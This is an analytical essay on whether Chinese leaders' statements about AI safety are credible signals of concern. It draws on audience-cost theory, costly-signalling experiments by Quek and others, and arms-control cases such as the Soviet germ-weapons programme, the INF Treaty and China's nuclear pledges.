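Public statements have an advantage over private ones if somebody at home would punish the leader for breaking them. Voters can do this in a democracy. The political scientist Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most types of autocracy can create these "audience costs" too, a finding that Trager includes in his survey. Senior officials or generals can remove a leader if they can coordinate without being stopped, but this makes the leader's statements more credible abroad only if foreigners can see that it could happen. The officials who ousted the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 first secured the support of the secret police, which he did not personally control. Weeks's main exception was regimes in which one person controls the security services and senior appointments.

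China has moved towards that exception under Xi, who ended the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and has purged many senior officials and generals. Politburo members may still be able to punish Xi for a failure, but that possibility does little to make his promises credible if foreigners can't tell whether it exists.

Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, looked at a wider audience. Anti-foreign protests are politically damaging for the government to repress and may turn against it, so allowing them signals resolve, while repressing them reassures the foreign government. ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's book, explains that leaders who repress protests spend political capital at home to cooperate abroad. The book's cases end in 2012, when Xi became Party leader. AI safety has no comparable street movement,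 and deleting nationalist posts against a deal with Washington would hurt the Party much less than clearing a crowd.

Other research adds to the doubt. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, which estimates these costs by country, finds that a free press matters as well as the type of regime, and China doesn't have one. Trager also notes that the theory implies leaders who mean what they say should make the most explicit threats they can, yet real leaders often hedge. Politburo texts on AI are so general that it would be hard to show anyone had broken them.

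Retreating from an AI-safety pledge would probably do Xi little political harm at home. According to a summary by PoliSciData, Chinese citizens disapprove when their government threatens force and does nothing, but a safety pledge is a promise of restraint towards a rival. If Beijing abandoned a joint limit to catch up with the United States, nationalists might well applaud, and developers and the army would gain. Scientists who had warned of a catastrophe would object, but they can't remove a leader. The public might become angry after a serious accident if people learned that the government had dropped a safeguard that could have prevented it.

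Until then, people at home may be more likely to resent a leader for keeping such a pledge than for breaking it. That makes the pledge a poor guarantee, but a leader would have to be willing to risk some resentment to announce a clear limit to a nationalist public.

### When a speech is an order

In a party-state, a leader's words are also instructions to officials. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, foreign governments can't enforce the statement, so it is worthless to them as a promise, but Chinese officials may later have to show that they followed it. Ministries put the phrase into their plans, funding bodies invite proposals on it, and provincial leaders cite it in reports to their superiors. Researchers who had struggled to get money for safety work may find it easier, and an official who neglects the subject may miss a promotion.

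An insincere statement can have unwanted effects at home if officials act on it. Suppose a leader who did not fear AI told the country to put safety ahead of speed, purely to impress Washington. Regulators might delay new models and local governments might shelve projects, because no official would want to ignore the order. The leader would see those delays as waste, whereas one who did fear AI would want at least some of them. In 1989, the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons described the general pattern, in which a speaker who would lie to one listener in private may tell the truth when two are listening, because the lie would also mislead the second.

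Leaders can warn about AI risk without slowing development. They can leave the warning to the Foreign Ministry, which has no authority over AI developers. They can pair it with a call for faster development and let officials choose which to follow, or privately tell officials to carry on as before. Or they can call only for *anquan* ("safety" or "security"), which regulators may take as a request for more censorship.

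The best evidence of what an instruction meant is how officials acted on it. The Third Plenum's clause on overseeing AI *anquan* was an instruction, and later spending, appointments and rules can show how officials interpreted it.

### Why a rival discounts a true warning

A government or company that has found real evidence of danger may have trouble convincing its rivals. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two competing AI labs, each with a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A lab that persuades its rival to slow down may gain ground in the race, so it has a motive to exaggerate. The rival knows this and may suspect manipulation even when the warning is true.

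The paper describes a "hysteresis trap", in which each lab sets its risk threshold for acting too high because it fears losing its position. Even a compelling warning then fails to bring about joint action. The paper also finds that selective disclosure can backfire, because a lab that shares only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe can undermine trust in shared evidence generally. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

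*Racing to Ruin* (2026), a related model of an AI race, reaches a similarly pessimistic conclusion about low trust. Each side expects that the other probably wouldn't follow if it stopped, so the race goes on forever. In this model, easier verification lets a rival respond to a halt more quickly, but it also tempts each side to wait for the other to stop first.

Governments have the same reasons for suspicion as labs. Amodei's essay called for tighter chip controls, which gave Beijing an obvious reason to treat the essay's warning about AI as a competitive move. As long as China is behind, Washington has a similar reason to discount Chinese warnings. Beijing could make its warnings more credible by sharing test results that American labs could reproduce, including reassuring ones.

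### What makes a statement more informative

Five features make a statement better evidence of concern:

- It has a domestic audience. An order to Chinese regulators can cost an insincere leader something, while a speech to foreign diplomats usually can't.
- Its content is specific. Yoder distinguishes what a state wants from how badly it wants it, and a call for human control reveals only a goal that hardly anyone opposes. A statement that names a danger and says who must do what about it is easier to check.
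- Several agencies repeat it, especially agencies with different interests. A ministry that exists to promote industry has less reason than a safety institute to add warnings of its own. CSET also finds that compatible messages from government and company leaders can make AI commitments more credible.
- The speaker pays a price for it, such as lost customers, a weaker bargaining position or criticism from nationalists.
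- Something measurable follows, such as a budget, a testing centre with staff or a delayed model. If the statement sets a date, outsiders can also learn something when nothing happens.

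## Experiments on how people read costly signals

Signalling theory describes what a careful observer should conclude from a costly act. Political scientists have tested whether real people reach the same conclusions by paying volunteers to play simple games and asking survey respondents to judge imaginary crises. Most of these experiments are about threats of war. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to test how people judge one state's AI commitments to another, so the evidence applies to China only by analogy.

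### Which costs people believe

Quek tested sunk costs, tied hands, instalment costs and reducible costs on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z withdrew from a disputed territory. The text then described one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale from "costless" to "extremely costly". Respondents rated how likely X was to carry out its threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). About 140 people read each of the twelve versions.

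| Kind of cost | Rating at cost 0 | Rating at cost 2 | Rating at cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (may be chance) |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

For three of the four kinds, a small cost was no more convincing than no cost. Quek connects this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Instalments were the least convincing, perhaps because people discount future costs. A Chinese testing institute that needs new funding every year would be a signal of this kind.

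Only reducible costs raised the ratings at the low level, but this result is less secure than it looks. In the experiment, X got the whole cost back if it carried out the threat. So if Z refused to withdraw, X broke even by fighting and lost the full amount by backing down, just as it did with tied hands. The ratings for the two kinds of cost are nearly the same at costs of 2 and 10. They differ mainly at a cost of 0, where only the wording differs. That gap, 4.45 against 3.11, is bigger than the whole effect of a high sunk cost, so some of the differences between kinds of cost may come from how Quek phrased them.

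### Senders who pay and receivers who ignore it

*Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013) reports earlier experiments that also looked at who sends costly signals, though only with sunk costs. A sender threatens to fight a receiver over a prize. Half the senders are resolved and will always fight, and half are bluffing and never will, but the receiver can't tell which. The sender can make the threat for free or pay 2 points to make it. A bluffer gets at most 1 point by paying and at least 2 by not paying, so it should never pay. A receiver who sees a paid threat should therefore stay out, and one who sees a free threat should confront the sender.

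| | Online game | Laboratory game |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 339 American adults, one round | 64 MIT students, three rounds |
| Resolved senders who paid | 30% | 49% |
| Bluffers who paid | 11% | 10% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a paid threat | 55% | 71% |
| Receivers who stayed out after a free threat | 51% | 56% |

Resolved senders were much more likely to pay, as the theory predicts, although most didn't. Online, receivers barely reacted to payment. The 15-point difference in the laboratory could be chance, but a larger sample might have confirmed it. When Quek asked the students afterwards, they rated paid threats as more likely to be genuine than unpaid ones, at 3.82 against 2.71 on the same 0-to-6 scale. The online ratings were almost identical.

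The online receivers ignored useful evidence. Quek matched them with decisions from earlier players. Of those players, 9 of 15 resolved senders and 3 of 15 bluffers had paid, so a paid threat had a 75% chance of being real. Confronting the sender earned 2 points if the threat was real and 10 if it wasn't, so confronting a sender who had paid earned 4 on average, while staying out earned 6. Receivers did not know how often earlier players had paid, but they knew the payoffs and could have worked out that bluffers had no reason to pay. Nearly half of those who saw a paid threat confronted the sender anyway.

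This meant that even resolved senders were better off not spending the points. They earned 6 more points when the receiver stayed out, so spending 2 points was worthwhile only if it made that outcome at least 33 percentage points more likely. The increase was 4 percentage points online and 15 in the laboratory. A Chinese government that feared AI but expected Washington to react like these receivers would have good reason not to make a sacrifice, and outsiders might then mistake its inaction for indifference.

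The games also give a rough sense of how large likelihood ratios are in practice. Resolved senders were about 2.7 times as likely as bluffers to pay online and about 5 times as likely in the laboratory. An observer who initially saw a 40% chance that the sender was resolved would raise that to about 65% after seeing a paid threat online, or 77% in the laboratory. The ratios were no higher even though Quek designed the payoffs so that no bluffer should pay, and real governments' motives are much less clear-cut. Analysts should therefore be slow to assign a ratio as high as 10 to anything Beijing does.

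Costless messages often work better than one might expect. In Quek's 2017 survey, 54% of respondents who read about a threat with zero sunk cost found it credible. In *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, Tingley and Walter (2011) ran paid laboratory games between defenders and potential entrants and found that cheap talk can substantially affect behaviour.

Another of the 2013 experiments suggests what people look at instead of sunk costs. Quek told 425 American adults that a country had mobilised its army over a territorial dispute, and varied the costs of both the mobilisation and the threatened war.

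| | Mobilisation very costly | Mobilisation not very costly |
|---|---|---|
| War would be very costly | 4.72 | 4.51 |
| War would not be very costly | 5.37 | 5.48 |

The cost of mobilising made no significant difference, but respondents found the threat more credible when war would cost little. This is a sensible way to judge whether a country will do what it says, but a poor way to judge concern about AI, because the promises that are easiest for Beijing to keep are also the ones an unconcerned government would most readily make.

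### Officials, hawks and prior distrust

Online volunteers may be a poor guide to how officials think. The best available check is *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, which tested Israeli parliamentarians and the public. Both groups responded to the same signals. A talk by Kertzer (2019), in *Resolve in international politics*, describes experiments on 89 current and former members of the Knesset, 64% of whom had served on its Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee. Kertzer reports "striking similarities" between how they and the public assessed resolve. This gives some reason to take the larger public samples seriously, although an experiment on 89 people can detect only fairly large effects.

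In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2020) used two survey experiments with the American public about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran to study how people's outlook on foreign policy affects their response to reassurance. People who had needed reassurance least changed their minds most after a costly concession. Hawks, who are more willing to use force and more suspicious of adversaries, tended to dismiss evidence that doves accepted, so the same signal widened the disagreement between the two groups.

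Americans in general may also be quicker to see hostility than goodwill. *Quick on the Draw*, a survey experiment on a representative American sample, found that people took mobilising even a small part of an army as credible evidence of aggression but did not see removing a large part as conciliatory. If they judge AI policy in the same way, one Chinese military AI project could outweigh several expensive safety measures.

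A hawk can end up less convinced than others without being biased, because they may have started from a lower estimate. If a hawk starts at 10%, their estimate should still rise to 53% after an act with a likelihood ratio of 10. If they treat the ratio as only 2, it rises to 18%, and distrust has reduced the weight they give the evidence. *The Price of Peace* suggests that distrust has this effect.

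Yoder and Haynes ran a laboratory test of Kydd's model of reassurance, in which benign players can identify each other if the first-round stakes are the right size. Benign players did identify each other best at intermediate stakes, but the effect was far smaller than the model predicts. Even under the best conditions, players remained quite unsure about each other after cooperating, and many benign pairs ended up competing. Lower initial trust also made cooperation substantially harder, although in theory a smaller first step should have made up for it. So a request to Beijing with well-chosen stakes is still the most promising kind, but Washington would probably learn less from the answer than the model implies.

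### How Chinese citizens judge a retreat

Whether Beijing can credibly commit itself depends partly on how its citizens react when it backs down. Quek cites Weiss and Dafoe (2019) among the evidence that audience costs exist in authoritarian states. Weiss and Dafoe ran two survey experiments in China on territorial and maritime disputes. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of vague tough talk even when the government didn't act on it. Approval of restraint also rose when the government justified it by pointing to future success.

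In *Can China Back Down?*, a survey experiment about a crisis with Japan, Quek and Johnston (2018) looked for other ways to make a retreat acceptable. Disapproval fell when the government appealed to China's image of itself as a peaceful nation, cited the economic cost of a conflict or accepted mediation by the United Nations, but it rose when the government backed down in the face of an American military threat.

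Both studies were about force and territory, where national pride is strong, and neither tested a broken promise of restraint. If similar reactions apply to AI, a Chinese leader could accept limits under a UN agreement with less trouble at home than limits Washington had demanded. But such a concession is credible partly because nationalists might resent it, so one that Beijing can easily justify at home is weaker evidence of how much the leadership fears AI.

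### What games cannot show about governments

In these games and surveys, the experimenter told participants what a signal cost, but foreign governments have to estimate what an act costs Beijing. Quek also left real countries out of the 2017 survey to remove the effects of reputation and prior beliefs. That isolates the effect of cost but leaves out much of what an American official would have in mind when reading about China.

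Governments also have intelligence services, which may give them satellite images, intercepted messages and informants, while a survey respondent sees one paragraph. A government could learn that Beijing had privately told developers to ignore a public order, or that an order was stricter than the published text. Good intelligence could make officials believe a costly signal that Quek's receivers would have ignored. Intelligence could also mislead them, since a government that knows it is being watched can stage evidence. The games don't allow for either possibility.

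Individual volunteers with little at stake are also very different from a national security bureaucracy. Quek's online players earned about a dollar each. Kertzer lists group decision-making and cultural differences among the subjects that still need research. *Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers come to believe an adversary's reassurances, argues that costly signalling theory can't explain why they believe some signals and not others.

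### Two predictions to test on China

The experiments suggest that prior distrust weakens the effect of even costly signals. To test this on China, researchers could ask American officials and analysts to estimate Beijing's concern before and after an act, and calculate the likelihood ratio implied by each person's change. If hawks' ratios were consistently lower than doves', distrust would be reducing the weight hawks give the act as evidence. Singer and Colville's opposite readings of the Chinese companies' 2024 safety pledge would fit this pattern, but they may have given weight to different facts.

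The experiments also give reason to doubt that observers give weight to the costs that theory says they should. Researchers could show participants two invented Chinese orders to hold back an AI model, both equally expensive for developers, but one also useful to the censors. Participants who follow the theory should see the order that doesn't help the censors as better evidence of concern. If they rate the two about equally, they are judging by the size of the sacrifice and missing the censorship motive. Another version could vary how easily Beijing could keep the order in force, to test whether people mistake a promise that is easy to keep for one that shows fear of a catastrophe.

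## Past arms-control pledges and what they turned out to mean

Arms control involves generals, spies and secret budgets, which experiments on volunteers leave out. Outsiders also eventually learned what some governments had been doing when they made their pledges, so two Soviet cases and two Chinese ones can help calibrate the five tests. These cases are better evidence about compliance than about concern, because the hidden trait in each is whether the government meant to keep its promise, not whether it feared the weapon.

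### The germ-weapons ban

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The British draft also banned research and provided for on-site verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union dropped both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The Soviet Union therefore gave up almost nothing by signing, because it could break the ban in secret and other states had no right to inspect its facilities.

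When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, it was already preparing to violate it. The Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet bioweapons programme at the end of 1971. Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, counts 40 to 50 facilities and about 65,000 staff. The state hid many of the facilities inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made medicines and veterinary products.

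Western governments mostly relaxed. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how they reassigned experts, closed intelligence desks and cut budgets. In 1979, the year anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous". Soviet authorities blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later.

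The decisive evidence came from a defector rather than a treaty procedure. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government about the programme as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Leitenberg found Politburo documents showing that he knew about it. Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, under American pressure.

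The United States had sent a much costlier signal. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, before there was a treaty, and journalists watched the military dispose of its stocks. Yet the Soviet health minister complained that his tour of former American weapons buildings in August 1972 was superficial. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that the KGB kept telling Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. The KGB's chiefs probably knew this was false, but Soviet officials who wanted a larger programme of their own had an interest in maintaining the suspicion. Even a true and costly signal can fail if the people who interpret it benefit from disbelieving it.

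### Inspectors and tank divisions

In December 1987 Gorbachev and President Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. American inspectors visited Soviet bases, watched the destruction and kept a permanent team outside a missile factory at Votkinsk. Any secretive military would have disliked admitting them, but a government that planned to hide missiles would have had far more to lose.

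A year later Gorbachev went further without asking for anything in return. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, he said that the Soviet armed forces would shrink by 500,000 people, about a tenth, within two years. Six tank divisions would leave East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary and disband by 1991. Assault-landing and river-crossing units would leave too. An army needs these forces to invade Western Europe, so a government planning an invasion would have given up more than one that only wanted to defend itself. The pledge also set Gorbachev against the Soviet general staff, which had fiercely opposed unilateral cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times (1988).

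American officials were wary of the Soviet troop cuts at first. Some in the military worried that the "gift" would lull allies into spending less on defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin 'Gift' of Troop Cut* (1988). Even after the cuts, Soviet conventional forces in Europe would still be larger than NATO's. Goodwill was also not the only plausible motive. In *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, the Heritage Foundation pointed to a struggling economy and an overextended empire, and thought Gorbachev might want either a genuine accommodation or a divided Western alliance.

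The public was quicker to change its mind. In documents published by the National Security Archive (2018), senior Italian officials complain to an American envoy that defence budgets would be hard to maintain because voters felt less threatened by the Soviet Union. President-elect Bush asked for time to review the issues, and in the Archive's view this lost at least a year of possible arms reductions. Sceptics could then watch whether the troops left. Soviet forces also stayed in their barracks in 1989 while communist governments fell across Eastern Europe, which was stronger evidence than the speech.

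But Gorbachev was less open about biological weapons than about missiles. In the winter of 1987, Smithson reports, he approved a five-year, billion-dollar plan to expand the Soviet germ-weapons programme by developing new agents and building production plants. The INF Treaty let Americans into Soviet missile bases at around the same time, but gave them no right to inspect this programme. Anyone who concluded from the treaty that Moscow could be trusted on arms control in general would have been badly wrong.

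### Why governments keep most treaties

States keep most of the treaties they sign, usually without anyone having to punish them. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept this but argue that it does not show that a signature is good evidence of intent without inspectors.

Governments choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect to break, so a good compliance record may show only that the commitments were easy to keep. "Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?" illustrates this with a school-board member who has cut the budget for music. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears equally few wrong notes in both, and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals. But the orchestras in her district may have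 switched to easier pieces.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. The first Strategic Arms Limitation agreement, in 1972, froze the number of land-based long-range missile launchers at roughly existing levels and let both sides add submarine missiles. The second, in 1979, left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. Agreements this shallow are easy to keep, so compliance is weak evidence that a government would accept real limits.

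Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits. In a numerical example, two countries begin with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of retaliating forever sustains a cut of only about 37%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was unusually ambitious, but its enforcement was too weak, and all the parties violated it. Japan did so systematically, and the United States failed to detect most of its violations.

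The INF Treaty required states to change their behavior more than either of the earlier agreements did, but Downs and colleagues doubt that it required as much change as it seems to. The Soviet political system was changing, and a government that already wanted fewer missiles gave up less by destroying them.

Signing a treaty is sometimes even evidence that a government does not intend to comply. *Why Do Authoritarian Regimes Sign the Convention Against Torture?* (Hollyer and Rosendorff 2010) models an autocrat who uses torture to stay in power. Signing makes torture riskier for the autocrat, because a deposed ruler who flees abroad is more likely to be extradited and tried. An autocrat who loses little by repressing can accept this added risk. By signing and torturing anyway, such a ruler shows opponents how determined the regime is, and they put less effort into overthrowing it.

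In the model, signing multiplies the cost of repression by a factor k. If k is below 1.5, every autocrat signs, so signing doesn't distinguish one from another. Above 1.5, only autocrats with low repression costs sign, and their number falls as k grows. The data fit this pattern reasonably well. Of 129 authoritarian regimes between 1985 and 1996, 74 never signed, and the signers tended to survive longer in office.

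A signature distinguishes the two types of government here, but the one that signs is the one that means to break the treaty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government that means to comply would sign with probability 0.2 and one that doesn't with probability 0.4. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so a signature lowers the estimated probability that the government means to comply from 40% to 25%. This mechanism requires the government to break the treaty openly, so it doesn't explain the Soviet case, in which Moscow hid its violations. It also seems unlikely that Beijing would sign an AI agreement to intimidate dissidents. Still, observers should ask which type of government gains more from signing before they treat a signature as good news.

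### China's no-first-use pledge

China tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964 and promised never to be the first to use one. China gave up nothing by making the promise, and inspectors can't check what a leader will do in a future crisis. The Wire China's *Why China's Nuclear Ambitions Are Worrying the World* says the policy has loopholes. In 2024 China proposed a no-first-use pledge to members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the draft would let a nuclear power withdraw if it thought its interests were threatened, and it mentions no binding way to ensure compliance.

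China has kept its 1964 pledge not to use nuclear weapons first for 62 years, but this is only limited evidence that the pledge restrained it, because no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, including those that made no such pledge.

The better defence of China's no-first-use pledge is how it built its forces. China kept a modest nuclear strategy for decades, according to a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it stores warheads apart from missiles until it prepares to strike. A small arsenal kept this way could not have disarmed the United States or the Soviet Union, and it left China more exposed to a first strike by either. A government that wanted the option of striking first would have had more reason to avoid that risk. Pan Zhenqiang, a former Chinese general, argued in 2018 that to abandon the policy "China would need to greatly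 expand its nuclear arsenal" (quoted in Mount 2024).

China had other reasons for this posture. It was poor for much of this period, and central storage helps the Party keep control of the warheads. So the posture was evidence that China meant the pledge, but not proof.

China has since expanded its arsenal, by the Pentagon's estimates, from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to the low 600s in 2024. Mount notes that the United States expects China to prepare many of its new silo-based and submarine-based weapons to launch on warning of an attack. This would be compatible with its no-first-use pledge if the warning were correct, since the enemy would have fired first. But a false alarm could make China the first to use nuclear weapons. Launching on warning also requires China to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime, which would remove the evidence that outsiders had relied on.

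That change is not complete. Analysts still think China stores nearly all its warheads separately, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). FDD (2026), a hawkish Washington think tank, believes Beijing may be moving beyond no first use. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) calls such worst-case predictions possible but not necessarily the most likely. A larger force could also be meant to survive an American first strike and retaliate.

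China's no-first-use pledge deserves less confidence than it did ten years ago, even though its wording hasn't changed, because China's nuclear posture now gives it less support. The nuclear build-up doesn't show that the pledge was insincere in 1964 or is insincere now.

### China and the nuclear test ban

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and carried out its last acknowledged test that year. It had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so stopping left China with much less data than the United States for designing new warheads. This was a sacrifice, although China also gained from limits on countries with more advanced arsenals.

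China has never ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but neither has the United States, so this is weak evidence about Beijing in particular. The lack of ratification does make compliance harder to check. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira (2026), in *Nuclear Testing*, explain that on-site inspections can begin only when the treaty enters into force, which still requires ratification by China and other countries. Meanwhile, a network of more than 300 monitoring stations is used to detect explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

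In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing others with yields in the hundreds of tons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Beijing calls the accusation a fabrication. DiNanno also said that China had used "decoupling", which muffles the seismic waves from an explosion.

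The public evidence can't settle the dispute. A station in Kazakhstan recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. According to NTD's *US Releases New Details on Alleged 2020 Chinese Nuclear Test*, the head of the test-ban organisation said its network detects explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. Their cause could not be identified with confidence from the data alone.

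Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that China has not carried out large nuclear tests for thirty years, but much less confident about small ones. Its handling of the monitoring equipment may be more informative than its denial. According to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, a 2020 State Department report accused China of blocking access to its seismic sensors. A complying government would usually gain from allowing access, although a secretive military might block it anyway.

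### Words, posture and inspection

The table applies the five tests to these acts, with the missile treaty and the troop cuts listed separately.

| Act | Cost when made | Costlier for an insincere government? | Other motives | Outside checks | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet signature of the germ-weapons ban | Almost none | No | Standing abroad | None | Easy, in secret |
| INF Treaty | 1,846 missiles and access to bases | Yes | Removing American missiles from Europe | Inspectors | Hard while inspectors were present |
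| 1988 troop cuts | Half a million troops and the generals' anger | Probably | Saving money, dividing NATO | Visible withdrawals | Slow and visible |
| No first use with a small, separated arsenal | Exposure to a first strike | Probably | Poverty, central control | Partial, through intelligence | The words at once, the posture over years |
| Chinese halt to tests | Less data for new warheads | Only for large tests | Limiting better-armed rivals | Seismic stations, for larger explosions | Quick, but visible if the test is large |

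A promise that nobody can check deserves a likelihood ratio close to 1, even if it is a treaty. A promise backed by military posture deserves a higher ratio, but only while the posture lasts, so analysts should watch the forces more closely than the wording. Acts open to inspection are the best evidence, but only about what the inspectors can see. Moscow cheated where nobody could inspect, and the dispute over Chinese nuclear testing concerns explosions too small for the monitoring network to identify.

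Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and these are unusually well known. The germ-weapons case is famous because a defector exposed it, while undiscovered cheating can't appear in any list. Most members of the same convention have never faced a serious accusation, so the Soviet example makes signatures look less reliable than they usually are. Two of the four cases also involve the same Soviet government, and neither Chinese case is over.

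The INF Treaty's success did not last either. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Missiles are also much easier to count than AI models. Biological weapons may be a closer comparison because, as Smithson notes, the equipment that produces them also makes medicines and dairy products, and the buildings look ordinary from above. Similarly, a data centre that trains a dangerous model could be running harmless commercial software the next day.

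## What Chinese leaders, agencies and experts say about catastrophic risk

Chinese leaders have talked about AI safety for years but have rarely said what they think could go wrong. In 2026 some of them became more specific. Xi spoke publicly about preventing loss of control, and an essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, mentioned a threat to human survival. Between Xi's remarks and the essay, the Minister of State Security published a long list of AI dangers that did not include loss of control or a threat to human survival.

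| Date | Speaker and setting | Main audience | Key words | Danger named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun, ambassador to the UN, at the Security Council | Foreign diplomats | "runaway wild horse" | AI beyond human control |
| July 2024 | Central Committee, Third Plenum decision | Chinese officials | "ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" | None specified |
| January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang, vice premier, at Davos | Foreign politicians and executives | "reckless competition" | None specified |
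| April 2025 | Xi, Politburo study session | Chinese officials | "firmly retain the initiative" | None specified |
| July 2026 | Xi, World AI Conference in Shanghai | Chinese and foreign | "forestall loss of control" | Loss of control |
| September 2026 | Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security, magazine essay | Chinese officials | "political, institutional and ideological security" | Subversion, hacking, espionage and others |
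| November 2026 | Qing Yuan, essay in *Qiushi* | Party officials | "threaten human survival" (translated) | Loss of control, human survival |

### From general formulas to loss of control

The Third Plenum's clause on AI reads differently depending on the translation. In the Party's official English version, China would "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system." The Party's translators chose "safety" for *anquan*, which can also mean "security", and made it the purpose of the system. The Chinese text is more ambiguous, and only the clause's place in the document suggests that it refers to large public dangers.

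At Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang said that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe threat that people ignore. He offered to discuss rules under the United Nations so that AI would become "Ali Baba's treasure cave" and not "Pandora's Box". MIRI quotes the speech as a promising signal, but Ding did not specify which dangers he meant. A country behind in AI would also have a reason to complain about competition that had nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

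Three months later Xi spoke to the Politburo about AI in very different terms, mostly those of competition. His main instruction, as translated in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026), was that officials should advance AI research, industry and applications, improve regulation, and "firmly retain the initiative in the development and governance" of the technology.

Xi went further in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, saying that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" because AI was advancing at "a staggering speed". DigiChina's *Forum* collected specialists' comments on the speech. In it, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls the remark Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Xi had raised loss of control in January, at a Politburo session on future technologies in general.

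Arcesati points out that Chinese officials have used "controllability" to mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" is narrower and probably refers to AI systems going wrong. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may mean he worries about flaws in the models as well as how people use them. But Arcesati found it unclear whether China's leaders fear misaligned AI the way foreign safety researchers do. The day before the speech, an essay in the Party's theory journal had suggested a broader idea of human control, in which people keep their own judgement and agency in a world full of AI.

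Xi gave safety more attention than leaders usually do. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group notes in the same collection that leaders used to put safety at the end of their remarks or mention it briefly alongside other topics. In Shanghai it was the second of Xi's four main points, after openness and innovation. Xi also reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China took this to mean that Beijing was not ready to give it up "just yet", despite the growing risk of releasing powerful models to everyone.

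### Two essays for officials

Chen Yixin's essay appeared in a Cyberspace Administration magazine on 13 September 2026. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), the first risk Chen listed was "hostile forces" using generated text, images and video to spread political rumours. The other risks he listed were automated hacking, foreign espionage and data leaks, restrictions on China's access to technology, laws that lag behind AI, and changes in warfare.

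The six risks do not include an AI system escaping human control. In the Chinese text, Chen discusses AI agents under espionage and leaks, because outsiders could take over users' devices remotely or obtain their personal data. These agents include the open-source tools nicknamed "lobster" that became popular in China in early 2026. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) sums up Chen's concern as a threat to China's political, economic and social stability.

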